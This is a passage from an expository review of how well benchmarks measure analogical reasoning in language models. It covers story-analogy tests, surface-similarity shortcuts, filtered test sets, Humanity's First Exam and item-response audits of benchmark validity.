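The ARN paper also doesn't report for which solvers its original two-option format was trivial in preliminary experiments. Strong models may have solved it by understanding the stories, but if a crude solver also succeeded, the format has a shortcut.

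### Small models on near and far analogies

Khojasteh and colleagues do separate near from far, but only for two models with 8 billion parameters. They also built a system called YARN, which maps one story onto another in explicit steps:

1. A language model splits each story into short event phrases, such as "Johnny had too many projects".
2. It rewrites each phrase in more general terms, here "tasks workload", and can add a label such as "struggle".
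3. A program takes two events from the query, a and b, and two from an option, c and d, and scores the match as ½[cos(a, c) + cos(b, d)], using embeddings of the phrases.
4. It accepts the highest-scoring matches first and skips any that would pair one event with two others.
5. It adds up the accepted scores and chooses the option with the highest total.

Because the total is a sum, an option with more events can win just by being longer.

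| Solver | StoryAnalogy questions | ARN, near analogies | ARN, far analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B, answering directly | 37% | 52% | 52% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning first | 41% | 79% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, answering directly | 23% | 76% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning first | 28% | 75% | 41% |
| YARN with Qwen, event phrases only | 17% | 67% | 24% |
| YARN with Qwen, general phrases and labels | 46% | 63% | 47% |

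When both models reasoned before answering, they did well on near analogies but scored below chance on far ones. GPT-4 had the same weakness in 2023, when it averaged about 44% on far analogies. Small models therefore still tend to choose the story that looks similar.

However, accuracy depends heavily on the prompt. For the results in the table, Khojasteh and colleagues asked the models to match events. When they instead gave Qwen whole sentences and asked for each story's high-level message, its accuracy without reasoning rose from 52% to 88% on near analogies but fell from 52% to 47% on far analogies. They suspect that models infer messages through learned shortcuts. A simpler explanation is that ARN counts two stories as analogous when they share a proverb, so a prompt about messages points the model to the feature that determines the correct answer.

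Khojasteh and colleagues object to ARN's answer key. Some of ARN's analogous stories match event by event, but others share only an outcome, and some illustrate the same rule through opposite events, as when one story has faithful children and the other has unfaithful ones. A solver that maps relations correctly would reject the pairs with opposite events and be marked wrong. This probably accounts for some of YARN's low scores on far analogies.

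On the StoryAnalogy questions, YARN scored 17% with plain event phrases, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The near distractors evidently misled it, as Cheng and colleagues intended, so matching content does not solve these questions, but matching sentence form might. In one item, "The judge made a sentence for the crime" goes with "The doctor made a diagnosis of the disease", which has nearly the same grammar. In a preliminary test, Khojasteh and colleagues turned each story into a graph of its meaning, counted the changes needed to turn one graph into another, and got about 60% right. They take this as a sign that the questions depend heavily on grammar. But such graphs record who does what to whom, which is part of what an analogy test should measure. A baseline that uses only parts of speech would test their explanation better.

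YARN's best score of 46% is also close to that of a much older model. According to *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026), ChatGPT originally got 44.2% of these questions right without examples and 33.1% after seeing three. These results don't show how a frontier model would do.

### Signs that scores still depend on cues

Surface similarity can solve most of the 18 story problems on which Lewis and Mitchell tested GPT-4. In *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models*, Inani, Kabra and colleagues (2025) computed BERT embeddings of each source story and its two options, then chose the option with the higher cosine similarity to the source.

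| Solver | Correct |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70% |
| BERT embeddings, cosine only | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85% |
| People | 85% |

Choosing by cosine similarity gave the right story in 14 of 18 problems. Guessing would do that well only about 1.5% of the time, so the stories almost certainly contain a cue, probably the matching sentence order that Lewis and Mitchell noticed. A score of 80% on these problems is therefore weak evidence of analogical reasoning.

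That doesn't mean people or large models relied on the cue. People did no better on the problems where the cosine most clearly favored the right story (the correlation was −0.03). Llama 3.1 70B rose to 91.5% when it first wrote itself hints about the stories, which suggests it could make some use of the causal structure. Still, there are only 18 problems, and although Inani and colleagues ran each one 100 times, this averages out the randomness in a model's answers without adding new stories.

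On other collections, surface similarity misleads models instead of helping them. In *Zero-shot Comparison of Large Language Models (LLMs) Reasoning Abilities on Long-text Analogies*, Combs, Bihl and colleagues (2025) tested many models on two sets of stories. GPT-4 had the best score on one set, at 70%, and GPT-4o had the best score on the other, at 46.4%. On the harder set, all but nine models scored below chance. Combs and colleagues report that the models gave too much weight to similar characters and settings. Such a model can score well or badly depending on which distractors the designer chose.

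*ADAGE* (2026), a newer test, provides some evidence of the same habit. Models match short scenarios with proverbs, and the near distractor is the proverb with the highest embedding similarity from outside the right answer's theme. In a Japanese item, a math teacher checks exam papers twice before handing them out. The answer is "Tap the stone bridge before crossing", and the near distractor is "Experience is worth more than a tortoise's shell". Seven models got the item wrong, and four of them chose the near distractor. With three wrong options, random errors would have led two or three models to choose it, so this single item is very weak evidence.

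*Caliper* (2026) has stronger evidence about frontier models. It replaced nouns in two benchmarks of everyday reasoning, CRASS (questions about what would have happened otherwise) and e-CARE (questions about causes and effects). Nine frontier models lost an average of 29.6 percentage points on CRASS and 18.0 on e-CARE, and each lost points on both. Smaller models that the researchers ran themselves lost 27.0 and 11.1 points. The frontier models' greater ability clearly did not prevent these losses, although they also had more to lose because their original scores were higher.

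These losses show that the models need the nouns, but not that they used them as a shortcut. If "The balloon touched the needle" becomes "The X touched the Y", nobody can work out that something burst. A person would lose points too, because everyday causal reasoning depends on knowing what things are. The models' answers changed slightly more often on items with more replaced nouns (a correlation of 0.23 on CRASS), which fits either explanation. As with the shuffled alphabets, human scores on the altered items would show how much of the loss comes from missing information.

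### Tests built to make models fail

The opposite error is to treat low scores on a deliberately difficult test as a measure of general ability. The computer scientist Samuel Bowman warned about this in his 2022 paper *The Dangers of Underclaiming*. He argued that researchers reacting against hype often play down what language models can do, for instance by citing older models' failures as if they applied to current ones. He wrote that this harms the researchers' credibility and leaves people less prepared for the effects of more capable systems.

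*SemEval-2026 Task 4* shows that filtering test items can hide much of what models are able to do. The solver reads a plot summary and decides which of two others is more similar in theme, course of action and outcome. In the example from the guidelines, Anna loses her purse and gets it back from Dan, who found it. In the better match, a stranger returns a lost ring, while in the other option a man finds his own backpack. In a pilot, language models solved such items very well, only slightly worse than people. The organizers then kept only the items on which two commercial models disagreed.

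When two models disagree on an item with two options, exactly one of them is right. The two filter models therefore had to average 50% on the remaining items, however good they were. If each model is right 95% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they disagree on 9.5% of all items, and each is right on half of those. Someone who saw only the filtered scores would conclude that both were guessing.

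The remaining items were hard for people as well. Two annotators agreed on 831 of 1,237 items. The organizers estimate that a single annotator is right 78% of the time and that the final labels are right at most 89% of the time. The best of the 44 systems scored 78%, which the organizers describe as roughly on par with one annotator.

The system may be better than that, because its 78% measures agreement with imperfect labels, while the annotator's 78% is an estimate of agreement with the truth. Let t be the system's true accuracy. If its errors are unrelated to those in the labels, it matches a label when both are right or both are wrong:

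0.89t + 0.11(1 − t) = 0.78

This gives a t of about 0.86. The estimate would be lower if the system tends to make the same mistakes as the annotators, which is plausible for ambiguous stories. The filter weakened one cue, since choosing the story with more shared words scored only 56%. But the 78% is weak evidence of how well the system would do on ordinary pairs of stories.

### Humanity's First Exam

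In November 2026, Google DeepMind published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 544 prompts that are easy for people, grouped in families of four. Each family has a seed question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them.

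Kelly and colleagues also selected questions that models got wrong. They kept a seed question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries and reviewers found the failure absurd for such a capable model. This filter is milder than SemEval's, because a question could qualify with only one failure in the models' 20 tries. It still makes the prompts harder for models than a random sample of easy tasks would be.

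The top five of the 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. They solved every family when one success in four was enough. When all four prompts in a family had to be right, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Faisal names GPT-6.2 Astra as the highest-scoring model.

As with contrast sets, unrelated errors would explain much of that drop. With such errors, single-try scores of 96% to 98% would give family scores of 85% to 92%. The actual family scores are close to this, so they don't particularly suggest that the models use a cue that works on one variation and fails on another. The family score is still more useful than the single-try score for somebody who wants to automate a task.

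The errors also have little to do with surface similarity in text. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of the wrong answers were on visual perception, where extra reasoning helped far less than on text and symbols. Their list of abilities includes structural analogy, but that category contains no prompts. The exam is good evidence that frontier models still misread pictures, but it doesn't test whether they can match relations between stories.

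### How often authors justify their benchmarks

Whether a score overstates or understates an ability depends on what the benchmark measures, which many benchmark papers do little to explain. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) started from 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini reduced them to 522. Then 29 experts read the remaining papers and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

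| What the paper does | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it measures | 78.2% |
| Presents evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compares results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The 53.4% is a generous count where shortcuts are concerned, because Bean and colleagues accepted arguments such as that the tasks came from real programming work, and real tasks can contain cues too. However, a benchmark can be valid even if its authors never argued that it was. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect). The figure for statistics is harder to dispute, and it matters here because several disputes in earlier sections, including the one over GSM-Symbolic, were about differences that chance could explain.

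Scores can also overstate an ability when there is no shortcut. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The exam uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't predict how a model would do with larger numbers.

### Auditing benchmarks from the scores alone

Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, which the Allen Institute for AI released in September 2026, is a method for working out what a benchmark measures from the pattern of right and wrong answers. It uses item response theory, a technique from psychological testing. With two abilities, a standard form of the model is:

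log [p / (1 − p)] = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d

Here p is the chance that a model answers a question correctly, θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, a₁ and a₂ measure how strongly the question depends on each, and d is its difficulty. Suppose a question has a₁ = 0.2 and a₂ = 1.5, and a model has a 50% chance of solving it. One more unit of the first ability would raise that chance to 55%, while one more unit of the second would instead raise it to 82%. The question therefore mostly tests the second ability, even if the benchmark's title suggests otherwise.

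Ai2 analyzed the results of 100 models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, using a program that wasn't told what each benchmark was for. The program found two abilities, which Ai2 identifies as safety and general reasoning. Most of the benchmarks measured what they were meant to. BBQ, which tests for social stereotypes, was an exception. It is usually counted as a safety benchmark, but its scores depended much more on reasoning. One of its questions is about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, and a model has to keep track of who did what before stereotypes become relevant. A low score may therefore reflect confusion instead of bias.

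This kind of audit groups questions that the same models get right, so it can miss the shortcuts that matter most for reasoning tests. If stronger reasoners are also better at spotting a telltale option, questions with telltale options will look like good measures of reasoning. Ai2 counts MMLU-Pro as a general reasoning benchmark, yet Chandak and colleagues' small model answered 41% of its questions correctly without seeing them. The audit works best alongside partial-input baselines, which can find cues but can't show which ability the other items measure.

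### What proofs of open theorems add

The clearest evidence that frontier models can reason comes from outside these benchmarks. Kelly and colleagues begin with recent results in mathematics, including AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and a reported formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in Lean 4. Lean 4 is a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Surface similarity can't explain such results, because there was no existing proof for the models to memorize and the checker rejects arguments that only look valid.

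Because of this, a model's failure on far analogies or altered puzzles no longer supports the common claim that language models in general only match surface patterns. The model may have a specific weakness, or the test may have a flaw. This reasoning does not cover the small models in YARN's experiments, which have proved no such theorems and scored below chance on far analogies.

However, the proofs do not make any particular benchmark valid. On the 18 story problems, a solver that compares embeddings scored 78% and GPT-4o scored 82%. If a model that can prove theorems also scored 80%, the test would fail to distinguish it from the embedding solver. Even a capable model may rely on surface similarity when that is enough to solve an item.

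Proving a theorem also differs from answering a fixed set of questions because a proof checker lets researchers discard every failed attempt, so one success is enough. Similarly, the top models solved every family in Humanity's First Exam when one right answer in four was enough. A benchmark score, however, is supposed to measure how often a model succeeds. A model can therefore prove a famous theorem and still make mistakes on easy tasks.

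Lee and colleagues tried to correct for both kinds of error in their word analogy experiments. They first checked whether a model had learned the facts behind each analogy. If it hadn't, they dropped the item, because a wrong answer could come from missing knowledge instead of poor reasoning. They also dropped items that the model could answer without the complete first pair. If a model produces "George Orwell" when given only the third word, the answer doesn't show that it compared two relations.

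Both exclusions depend on the model, so each model is tested on a different set of items. A model that knows more facts keeps more items, and some of those may be harder. A fair comparison of two models would have to use only the items that remain for both. Dropping every item that a model can answer from the third word also removes some that it would have solved by using the relation, so the test measures relational reasoning more cleanly but on a narrower set of analogies.
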